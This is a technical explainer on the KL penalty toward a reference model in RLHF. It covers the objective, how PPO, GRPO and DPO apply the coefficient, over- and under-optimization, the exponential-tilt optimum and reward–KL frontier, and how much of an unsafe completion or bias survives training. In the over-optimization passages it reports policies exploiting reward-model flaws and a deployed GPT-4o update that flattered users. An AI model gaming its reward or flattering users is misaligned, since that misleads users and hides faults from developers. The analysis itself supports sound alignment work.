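# Costs of an overly strong KL penalty toward the reference model

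## The KL penalty and why training uses it

The KL penalty is a term developers add to the objective when training a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the model's score in proportion to how far the model has moved from a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the same model from before this training. Reinforcement learning comes late in a model's development, when the model already writes fluent text. The model answers prompts, receives a numerical reward for each response, and shifts toward the responses that earn more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint on that process, present in most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as of 2026. In *Lecture 10* of a course on the same material, Lambert adds that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents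 leave it out.

A coefficient sets the penalty's strength. If it is too small, the model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward. If it is too large, training changes the model little, so the model keeps most of the faults it started with.

### The objective

The language model under training is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The penalty measures the policy's distance from a frozen model, called the reference model. In RLHF, a third network, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number as the reward. Developers train it on human comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, so that it learns to score the chosen response higher. For tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, a program can supply the reward instead.

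Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective in its usual form:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is the policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The policy is π and the reference model is π_ref. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the KL divergence between them, also averaged over prompts, and β is its coefficient, which some papers write as λ or τ. When β is zero, there is no penalty. As β grows, the policy that maximizes the objective gets closer to the reference model.

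KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Each response contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by how often the policy writes it. The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero, and any difference makes it positive.

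Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one right and one wrong. The reference model produces the right one 20% of the time, and the trained policy produces it 60% of the time. The divergence is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.382 nats. If the right response gets a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, the average reward has risen by 0.4. The penalty subtracts 0.04 from that gain when β = 0.1 and 0.38 when β = 1. When β = 2 it subtracts 0.76, which is more than the gain, so the trained policy scores lower than the reference model on the penalized objective.

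Because the policy comes first in the KL divergence, the penalty is heaviest where the policy often writes something that the reference model rarely writes. If the reference model in the example gave the right response only once in a thousand times, a policy that gave it 60% of the time would have a divergence of 3.47 nats. This is about nine times the divergence in the original example, but the gain in reward would be only one and a half times as large.

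A language model can write too many possible responses to sum over them all, so training code estimates the KL divergence from responses sampled from the policy. It computes the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) under both models and adds up the differences.

### Where the coefficient enters

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm of early RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used it with a penalty at every token:

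−β · [ln π(token) − ln π_ref(token)]

The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, while the penalty accumulates with each token. If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, the penalty is 0.69β. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the token slightly increases the reward. Small per-token differences add up over a long response. A response of 300 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02 has a total penalty of 6β, or 0.6 units of reward when β is 0.1.

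Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, adds the KL penalty, multiplied by β, directly to the loss rather than including it in the reward. For each question, the policy writes a group of responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that response. The DeepSeekMath run used 64 responses per question and set β to 0.04. Instead of the plain log-ratio, it estimated the divergence with q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. This estimate has the same average as the log-ratio but is never negative. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which used GRPO to train a reasoning model, lists the placement of the KL term among the key differences from PPO.

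Both algorithms also use clipping, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. Clipping limits how far one update can move the policy from the slightly older version that generated the current batch of responses. That older version is not the reference model, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out in its account of GRPO. Many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model, and only the KL penalty measures that total distance.

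Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh responses during training. It works from pairs of responses that people have already compared, and it minimizes

−ln σ(β · ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β · ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The coefficient converts distance from the reference model into strength of preference. To represent a 90% preference for one response over another, the expression inside σ must equal ln 9, about 2.2. With β = 0.1 the two log-ratios must differ by 22 nats to reach that value; with β = 0.5 a difference of 4.4 is enough. A larger β therefore fits the same data with a smaller move, which is why it acts as a stronger penalty.

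### Over-optimization

A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its scores become less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the kind of text in them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, warn that the policy can exploit the reward model's weaknesses without improving. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. They also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic, which their human judges were not scoring.

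Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for an experiment of this size, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its scores were the gold reward, the independent standard for judging each policy. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which supplied the proxy reward that training maximizes. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. Over-optimization is the period when the proxy reward rises but the gold reward falls.

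For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with the curve R = d · (a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. (They write the constants as α and β, but their β is not the penalty coefficient.) The curve peaks at d* = exp(a/b − 1), and a policy at s times that distance has s · (1 − ln s) of the peak gain, whatever the constants. A run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps 85% of the gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's divergence keeps 61%. This suggests that a cautiously high penalty coefficient loses little average gold reward, but an average can hide a rare, serious fault. The curve also fits poorly near the starting point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and a heavily penalized run ends there.

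*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. Over-optimization has also affected deployed models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said, and withdrew it three days later. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert draws on OpenAI's account and traces the behavior to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the other rewards.

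All this supports limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model more strongly than it supports using a KL penalty to do so. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning. When they varied the coefficient, the gold reward still depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached, so a larger coefficient acted like stopping the run early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

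### Under-optimization and its costs

An overly strong penalty can also cause under-optimization, in which training stops short of gains in gold reward that the proxy reward could still have delivered. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats under-optimization and over-optimization as opposite errors in setting a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. In the paper's mathematical model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference model can then gain at most σ√(2K). A second bound on the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and grows only as √(ln M). The right KL limit therefore grows roughly with ln M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A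 lower limit leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, and a higher one risks over-optimization. The predicted scaling closely fitted the paper's experiments, in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward.

An overly strong penalty keeps reward gains small, preserves the reference model's faults and suppresses corrections. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, a policy held within half a nat of the reference model can improve by at most one standard deviation of the gold reward, and one held within an eighth of a nat can improve by at most half a standard deviation.

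The reference model's faults carry over to the policy because the penalty measures distance from all of the reference model's behavior, good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be able to recognize it, but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. If the reference model asserts it that often, a strong penalty keeps the policy near the same rate, even when the reward model correctly scores those answers as worse.

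The KL penalty hinders corrections most when the reference model almost never writes the better response. In the two-response example, the policy had to move nine times as far from the reference model to adopt a right answer that began at a probability of one in a thousand as to adopt one that began at one in five. The same coefficient can therefore allow training to improve something the model already does fairly often but prevent it from fixing something the model nearly always gets wrong.

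### Why "too strong" depends on the reward

Whether β is too large depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, the objective becomes 2·E[r] − β·KL, which equals 2·(E[r] − (β/2)·KL). The factor of 2 in front does not change which policy is best, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, so it depends on r and β only through their ratio. In the two-response example, β = 1 cancelled nearly the whole gain. Had the right response earned 10 instead of 1, the same β would have cancelled less than a tenth of the gain. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, since it raises every policy's score equally.

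A published KL coefficient, β, means little without the units of the reward. In InstructGPT, the difference between two rewards represents the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the original model's responses, so their unit is one standard deviation. When a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the unit is the difference between success and failure. In each case, a β of 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a unit from the reward for each nat of KL divergence.

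GRPO is an exception to the doubling rule. It divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so doubling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and β keeps its full strength. The division also makes the effective penalty vary from question to question. In a group of eight responses with rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response is correct and 0.5 if four are. A coefficient of 0.04 is then equivalent to about 0.013 units of the original reward per nat for the harder question and 0.02 for the easier one. If all eight responses receive the same score, every advantage is zero, and for that question only the KL term acts on the policy, pulling it back toward the reference model.

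## Calculating how much reward a coefficient allows

An exact formula gives the policy that maximizes the penalized objective for each prompt. A developer can use this formula to calculate the highest average reward that training with a given β can converge to. The calculation needs only a sample of the reference model's responses and their rewards, so the developer can do it before any training.

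The calculations below reuse the earlier two-response example, in which a good answer gets a reward of 1, a bad one gets 0, and the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time.

### The optimal policy

The policy that maximizes the objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses to the prompt. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is the exponential tilt of the reference model: it multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Two responses with equal rewards keep the same proportion to each other that they had in the reference model.

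The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective for any policy π gives

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β ln Z is the same for every policy. The KL term is zero for the tilt and lowers the score of every other policy, so the tilt has the highest score, β ln Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

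The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that physicists know the tilt as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s. Dymetman writes that research on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

As β shrinks toward zero, the tilted distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability. Zhao notes that language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability of a whole response can still be extremely small.

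### The ceiling on reward

For rewards of 0 and 1, the formula needs only the reference model's success rate, p. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to study which math problems a model can learn from. The normalizer is Z = (1 − p) + p · exp(1/β), and the optimal policy's share of good answers is p · exp(1/β)/Z. With p = 0.2 and β = 1, Z is 0.8 + 0.2 · 2.718 = 1.344, and the share is 0.544/1.344, or about 40%. Other coefficients give very different results:

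| β | Good answers at the optimum | Gain in reward | Variance approximation (0.16/β) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.4% | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.205 | 0.160 | 0.109 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.449 | 0.320 | 0.474 |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 0.774 | 0.800 | 1.452 |

These shares are upper limits. With β = 5, even a perfect optimizer would leave the model wrong on about 77% of its attempts. More training steps, larger batches or a better learning rate can only bring the policy closer to 23% correct.

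Some policies earn more reward than the tilt, but the objective scores them lower. With β = 1, the earlier policy with 60% good answers and a divergence of 0.382 nats scores 0.218, while the tilt scores β ln Z = 0.295 with only 40% good answers. Noisy updates may push a run above 40% for a while, but further training brings it back down.

The same formula also gives the β that a target requires. The tilt multiplies the odds of a good answer by exp(1/β), so the largest β that permits a target rate is 1 divided by the difference between the target's log odds and the reference model's. Going from 20% to 90% requires β of about 0.28 or less. If the reference model gives only one good answer in a thousand attempts, reaching 90% requires about 0.11 or less. A β of 0.2 permits 97% in the original example but only 13% with this weaker reference model.

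A real training set contains many prompts with different success rates, so the ceiling for the whole run is the average of the ceilings for the individual prompts. For GRPO, a developer must also multiply β by the standard deviation of each group's rewards before calculating the ceiling, to account for the normalization described earlier. In the example, the reference model's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4, so a nominal β of 5 initially acts like a β of 2. The conversion is approximate because the standard deviation changes as the policy improves.

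### A quick estimate for large coefficients

When β is large compared with the differences between rewards, a simpler formula is enough. The exponential exp(r/β) is then close to 1 + r/β, and Z is close to 1 + μ/β, where μ is the average reward under the reference model. The tilt therefore multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + (r − μ)/β. Averaging the reward with these weights gives

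gain ≈ Var(r)/β

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward over the reference model's responses. In the example the variance is 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16. With β = 5 the estimate is 0.032 and the exact gain is 0.034, an error of about 6%. With β = 1 the estimate is 22% too low. With β = 0.1 it gives a gain of 1.6, which is impossible because the reward cannot exceed 1.

Most of the error at β = 5 comes from the skewness of the rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which deals with rewards that are themselves uncertain, expands β ln Z as

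β ln Z = μ + σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + …

where σ² is the variance and κ₃ is the third central moment, a measure of skew. This is the best value of the penalized objective. The matching series for the gain in reward alone is σ²/β + κ₃/(2β²) + …, so when β is large the penalty cancels about half of the gain. In the example κ₃ is 0.096. At β = 5 the skew term adds 0.0019 to the estimate, which brings it to 0.0339, the exact gain to four decimal places.

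In this range, halving β doubles the gain. It also quadruples the KL divergence, which is approximately σ²/(2β²).

The variance in these formulas is the variance of rewards among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a model always solves half of its training problems and never solves the other half. Its rewards over the whole set have a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for rewards of 0 and 1, but the variance on each problem is zero, so the gain is also zero. A developer who puts the variance of the pooled rewards into the formula will overestimate how much reward the coefficient allows.

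For a single problem with rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time. Bae and colleagues use this to argue for training on problems of intermediate difficulty. They also present p(1 − p)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the KL divergence between the reference model and the tilt, with the reference model as the first argument. The expression approximates the divergence when β is large, but it is not a valid lower bound. With p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it gives 12.5 nats, while the true divergence is 4.3 nats.

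### The exact gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive a formula for the gain that holds for any β and any distribution of rewards:

gain = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The proof again starts from r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Averaging both sides over the tilt's responses gives an expected reward of β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β ln Z. Averaging over the reference model's responses gives −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β ln Z. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels β ln Z and gives the formula.

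In the example with β = 1, the divergence is 0.109 nats with the tilt first and 0.095 nats with the reference model first. These sum to 0.205, the gain in the table. The penalty offsets 0.109 of that gain, and the remaining 0.095 is the increase in the penalized objective, from 0.2 to 0.295.

This form is not much use before training, because both divergences involve a policy that does not exist yet. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference model:

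gain = Cov(r, exp(r/β)/Z)

The second quantity is the factor by which the tilt multiplies a response's probability. When β = 1, the factor is 2.023 for a good answer and 0.744 for a bad one. For rewards of 0 and 1, the covariance is the reward's variance times the difference between these factors, or 0.16 · 1.279 = 0.205. The calculation now uses only values that come from the reference model and the reward.

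### The reward–KL frontier

Each β gives one optimal policy, with one expected reward and one KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting the reward against the divergence for every β traces the reward–KL frontier, the highest expected reward attainable at each divergence. No training method can exceed this frontier, even if it uses no KL penalty.

Dymetman's paper contains a short proof that the tilt lies on this frontier. Any policy π with the same average reward as the tilt satisfies

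KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref)

so it must be at least as far from the reference model as the tilt is. No policy can get the same reward for less divergence.

The frontier's slope at each point equals β. With a coefficient of 0.5, the best policy moves away from the reference model until one more nat of divergence would add less than 0.5 to the average reward. In the example, going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 adds 0.244 to the reward and 0.365 nats to the divergence, for an average slope of 0.67, which is between the two coefficients. The frontier is steep near the reference model and flattens as good answers become common, so an overly large β stops the policy where further movement would still increase the reward substantially.

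Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, note that if rewards range from 0 to some maximum, the tilt's KL divergence is less than that maximum divided by β. (They write β for what is 1/β here.) This limits how far the policy can move, but the true distance is often much smaller. In the example with β = 1, the bound is 1 nat and the divergence is 0.109. Phan and colleagues calculated exact divergences for a toy model with eight possible outputs, moving the high rewards from common outputs to rare ones while keeping the range of rewards unchanged. The tilt stayed fairly close to the reference model when the common outputs had the high rewards and moved much farther when the rare ones did, so a developer needs to know more than the range of rewards to calculate what a coefficient allows.

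### Estimating the frontier before training

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn the covariance formula into an estimator that needs only samples from the reference model. When training and evaluation use the same reward, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take prompts like those in the training set and sample n responses to each from the reference model, with the sampling settings that training will use.
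2. Score every response with the training reward, including any rescaling that the training code applies.
3. Choose a β. For each prompt, calculate the average reward m, the average A of exp(r/β), and the average B of r · exp(r/β).
4. Estimate the gain as B/A − m, and the KL divergence as B/(βA) − ln A.
5. Average both estimates over the prompts, then repeat from step 3 with other values of β, reusing the same responses.

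When β is small, exp(r/β) can become too large for a computer to store. Subtracting the prompt's highest reward from all its rewards in steps 3 and 4 avoids this without changing either estimate.

Suppose ten responses to the example prompt include two good answers. With β = 1, A is 1.344 and B is 0.544, so B/A is 0.405. The estimated gain is 0.405 − 0.2 = 0.205, and the estimated divergence is 0.4046 − 0.2954 = 0.109 nats. These estimates match the exact values only because the sample happens to contain 20% good answers. About one in nine samples of ten responses would contain no good answers, and the estimated gain would then be zero for every β.

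Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the estimators on two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reference model and a reward model of the same size. The second was responding safely to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, which try to elicit harmful text. For this task, they used Zephyr-7B as the reference model and trained the reward model on human comparisons from a related safety dataset. They calculated the frontiers from 10,000 responses per prompt, with coefficients from 0.01 to 10.

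The gain estimates usually converged with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, and the frontiers from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided over most of their length. Samples of 10 or 100 responses underestimated the achievable reward and cut the frontier off too early. Convergence was slower for small β, because exp(r/β) then gives most of the weight to a few high-scoring responses. The estimates are therefore most reliable for large coefficients, which helps when checking whether a penalty is too strong.

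The estimate is less reliable when good answers are rare. If the reference model gives a good answer once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing no good answers. With β = 0.2, the true gain on that prompt is 0.128, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for the estimator's variance gives a standard error of about 0.11. In the original example, with 20% good answers and β = 1, the same sample size gives a standard error of 0.006 on a gain of 0.205. Averaging over many prompts reduces this random error. Quadrupling the number of responses halves it, once the sample is large enough for the formula to apply.

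Phan and colleagues study the same estimator in another form and show that the estimated KL divergence also can never exceed ln n, however far the tilt is from the reference model. The limit is 6.9 nats with 1,000 responses and 9.2 with 10,000, so the estimate can be far too low when the true divergence is large. They also prove that on average the estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and a numerical search suggests that the largest excess may be nearer 0.15. An estimate close to ln n means that a single response holds almost all of the weight and that the sample is too small for that β.

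The published frontier for the safety task ends at 9.14 nats, just short of the 9.21 that 10,000 responses allow, so its endpoint probably reflects the sample size more than the model.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared the frontier with real methods. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Its largest gain was 2.722 on the safety task, against an estimated limit of 2.764, and 0.385 on summarization, against a limit of 0.387. PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well below the frontier. The close match for best-of-N supports the calculation, although part of the match follows from how the limit is estimated. When β is very small, the estimator puts nearly all its weight on the best of 10,000 responses, which is the one best-of-10,000 returns.

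A high ceiling on the training reward does not guarantee an equal improvement in gold reward. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the tilt's weight for that response before renormalization is 65% too high when β = 1 and about twelve times too high when β = 0.2. The covariance formula can measure the effect, because it also works when one reward, r, guides training and another, r′, judges the result:

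gain in r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/β)/Z)

Aouad and colleagues made this kind of calculation with 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, weighting the responses by the proxy reward and averaging their gold rewards. When the reward used for weighting, r, differs from the reward being averaged, r′, step 3 must average r′ · exp(r/β). The published definition of the estimator by Monteiro Paes and colleagues swaps r and r′ in that term, which makes no difference when the two are the same.

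### The square-root rule

Before these exact results, researchers usually estimated the gain from the square root of the KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace the rule to experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, and to a proof by Mroueh and Nitsure that it is an upper bound when the rewards are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are no more common than under a suitable normal distribution. In its usual form the rule is

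gain ≈ σ · √(2 · KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model.

The rule is exact for the tilt when the rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution. The series for β ln Z then stops after the variance term, so the gain is σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives the rule. A coefficient of σ allows a gain of one standard deviation at a KL divergence of half a nat, and a coefficient of σ/2 allows a gain of two standard deviations at two nats.

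For normal rewards, the limit also applies to policies other than the tilt. No policy can score above β ln Z, so a policy's gain is at most β · KL + σ²/(2β). This holds for every positive β, not only the one used in training. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where it equals σ√(2 · KL). Aouad and colleagues use an equivalent argument to prove the same limit in their model.

Real rewards often have other distributions, so the rule can underestimate how much a policy can gain. In the example, σ is 0.4. With β = 1, applying the rule to the KL divergence gives a predicted gain of 0.187, but the true gain is 0.205. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy gains 0.449, more than one standard deviation, while staying within half a nat of the reference model. For rewards between 0 and 1, replacing σ with 0.5 makes the rule a valid but loose upper bound for any distribution.

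The error is much larger when good answers are rare. If the reference model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, σ is only 0.032. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy succeeds 96% of the time, at a KL divergence of 6.4 nats. The square-root rule predicts a gain of 0.11 at that divergence, less than an eighth of the actual gain.

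## Checking which unsafe completions and biases will survive

A developer can also use the exponential tilt to predict how often a fault will still occur after training. The fault might be an unsafe completion, meaning a response that helps with a harmful request, or a bias toward one opinion. This requires knowing β, how often the reference model shows the fault, and how much less reward a faulty response gets than an acceptable one.

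### The odds rule for a single fault

Suppose that all faulty responses to a prompt earn the same reward and that all acceptable ones earn Δ more. The tilt then multiplies the odds of the fault by exp(−Δ/β). (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.)

If the reference model gives an unsafe completion to a prompt 10% of the time, the odds of an unsafe completion are 0.111. With a reward gap Δ of 1 and β = 1, multiplying by exp(−1) = 0.368 reduces the odds to 0.041, so 3.9% of responses are still unsafe. Reducing that share to 0.1% requires dividing the original odds by 111. The natural logarithm of 111 is 4.71, so with the same reward gap, β must be at most 1/4.71, or about 0.21.

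The same calculation for other faults, still with a reward gap of 1, gives these remaining rates:

| β | Fault starts at 1% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82% | 8.3% | 45.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 0.61% | 6.3% | 37.8% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 0.37% | 3.9% | 26.9% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 1.5% | 11.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.007% | 0.07% | 0.67% | 5.7% |

With β = 1, training removes about 60% of a fault that starts at 10% but only 15% of one that starts at 90%.

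*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes safety training in which every reward lies between 0 and 1, so the largest possible gap is 1. For harmful prompts, the reward is 1 minus the average of two harmfulness scores, one from OpenAI's moderation service and one from an automated judge called StrongREJECT. A response that scores 0.5 on both loses only 0.5 in reward. If the reference model gave such responses 10% of the time, the trained model would still give them 6.3% of the time with β = 1.

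For GRPO, a developer must measure the gap between safe and unsafe rewards after the algorithm normalizes them. If one response in a group of eight is unsafe, a gap of 1 becomes 3.

Rewards usually vary within both the faulty and the acceptable responses. The exact factor is then the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's faulty responses, divided by the same average over its acceptable responses. A developer can estimate this factor from the same samples used to estimate the reward–KL frontier, once someone has labeled each response as faulty or acceptable. The labels should not come from the training reward, because they would then miss the same faults.

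Suppose the reward model scores one in twenty unsafe completions as if it were safe. With β = 0.2, the factor is then 0.056 instead of 0.007, and the 10% fault falls only to 0.62%. Reducing β further hardly helps, because even with no penalty, these misscored completions would still make up about 0.55% of responses.

The rule applies to each prompt separately, so an average over prompts can mislead. A fault rate of 10% might mean that the reference model fails 10% of the time on every prompt, or that it fails 99.9% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest. With β = 0.21, the overall fault rate falls to 0.1% in the first case but only to about 9% in the second, because the policy still fails roughly 90% of the time on the bad prompts.

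Detecting rare faults also requires large samples. If 1,000 responses contain no unsafe completion, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

### Removing a fault takes less KL divergence than adding a behavior

When the tilt changes a behavior's probability from p to q, the KL divergence is

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

Cutting the unsafe completion from 10% to 0.1% takes about 0.1 nats of KL divergence. Raising a good behavior from 1% to 99% takes about 4.5 nats, 45 times as much, because KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. In the first case, almost all of those responses come from the 90% that were already acceptable, and each has become only 11% more likely. In the second, almost all come from what used to be 1% of responses, and each is now 99 times as likely.

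Removing a fault completely takes −ln(1 − p) nats of KL divergence, where p is the fault's probability under the reference model. If a developer caps the divergence at half a nat per prompt, training can remove any fault with a reference probability of up to 39%, but it can raise a good behavior's probability from 1% to only about 22%. A strict KL limit blocks new good behavior, such as saying "I don't know" in a model that almost never does, before it blocks the removal of a rare fault.

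A developer should check whether a reported limit is per token or per response. The safety training in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* used what the paper calls a relatively large β, tuned to keep the KL divergence near 0.1 nats per token. Over a 100-token response, that adds up to about 10 nats, far more than is needed to remove a fault that appears in 10% of responses.

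With β = 1, much of the fault survives. Removing it takes little KL divergence, but the penalty still prevents this because the average reward would also rise very little. Reducing the fault from 10% to 3.9% adds 0.061 to the reward and 0.026 nats to the divergence. Reducing it further to 0.1% would add 0.038 to the reward and 0.074 nats to the divergence, so the penalty would outweigh the gain.

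A developer who considers one unsafe completion far worse than one unhelpful answer must therefore express that in the rewards. Widening the reward gap from 1 to 5 reduces this fault as much as cutting β from 1 to 0.2, without changing the penalty on other behavior.

### Faults the reference model strongly favors

Removal loses its advantage over addition when the fault is the reference model's usual response, because removing it then means making a rare alternative common. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) derives a threshold that helps in this case. The paper studies how far a company can change the recommendations of a commercial AI model whose developer has already fixed its values, and it represents the model's rigidity as a limit on how far its choices can move, in KL divergence, from their default distribution.

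If the model picks one of two options with probability p, making the other option the more common one requires a KL divergence of at least

½ · ln[1/(4p(1 − p))]

This reversal threshold is 0.51 nats when p is 90%, 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 nats at 99.9%. For a fault, this is the smallest KL divergence from the reference model that stops the fault from being the policy's usual response.

The odds rule gives the coefficient that permits such a reversal. With a reward gap of 1, the fault falls to 50% when 1/β equals the logarithm of its original odds. The table adds what it takes to go on to 0.1%:

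| Fault in the reference model | KL to reach 50% (nats) | Largest β for 50% | KL to reach 0.1% (nats) | Largest β for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | already lower | any | 0.10 | 0.212 |
| 90% | 0.51 | 0.455 | 2.29 | 0.110 |
| 99% | 1.61 | 0.218 | 4.59 | 0.087 |
| 99.9% | 2.76 | 0.145 | 6.89 | 0.072 |

A β of 0.2 nearly eliminates the 10% fault. It leaves a 99% fault at about 40% and a 99.9% fault at about 87%.

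Park tested the threshold by prompting models, without training them. The test used 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is legal but rising. Park sampled each model's choice 50 times under neutral wording and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, at least one kind of pressure reversed the choice in two of the four dilemmas with thresholds below 0.3 nats. Pressure did not reverse the choice in either of the two dilemmas with finite thresholds above 1 nat, or in any of the seven where the model had made the same choice all 50 times. The numbers are small, and changing a model's answer with a prompt differs from updating its weights, but the threshold is a mathematical fact about KL divergence and holds for training too.

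Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts, so training had harmless responses to reinforce. This avoided the hard case, in which the starting model gives few or no harmless responses.

### How the reference model distorts a split in preferences

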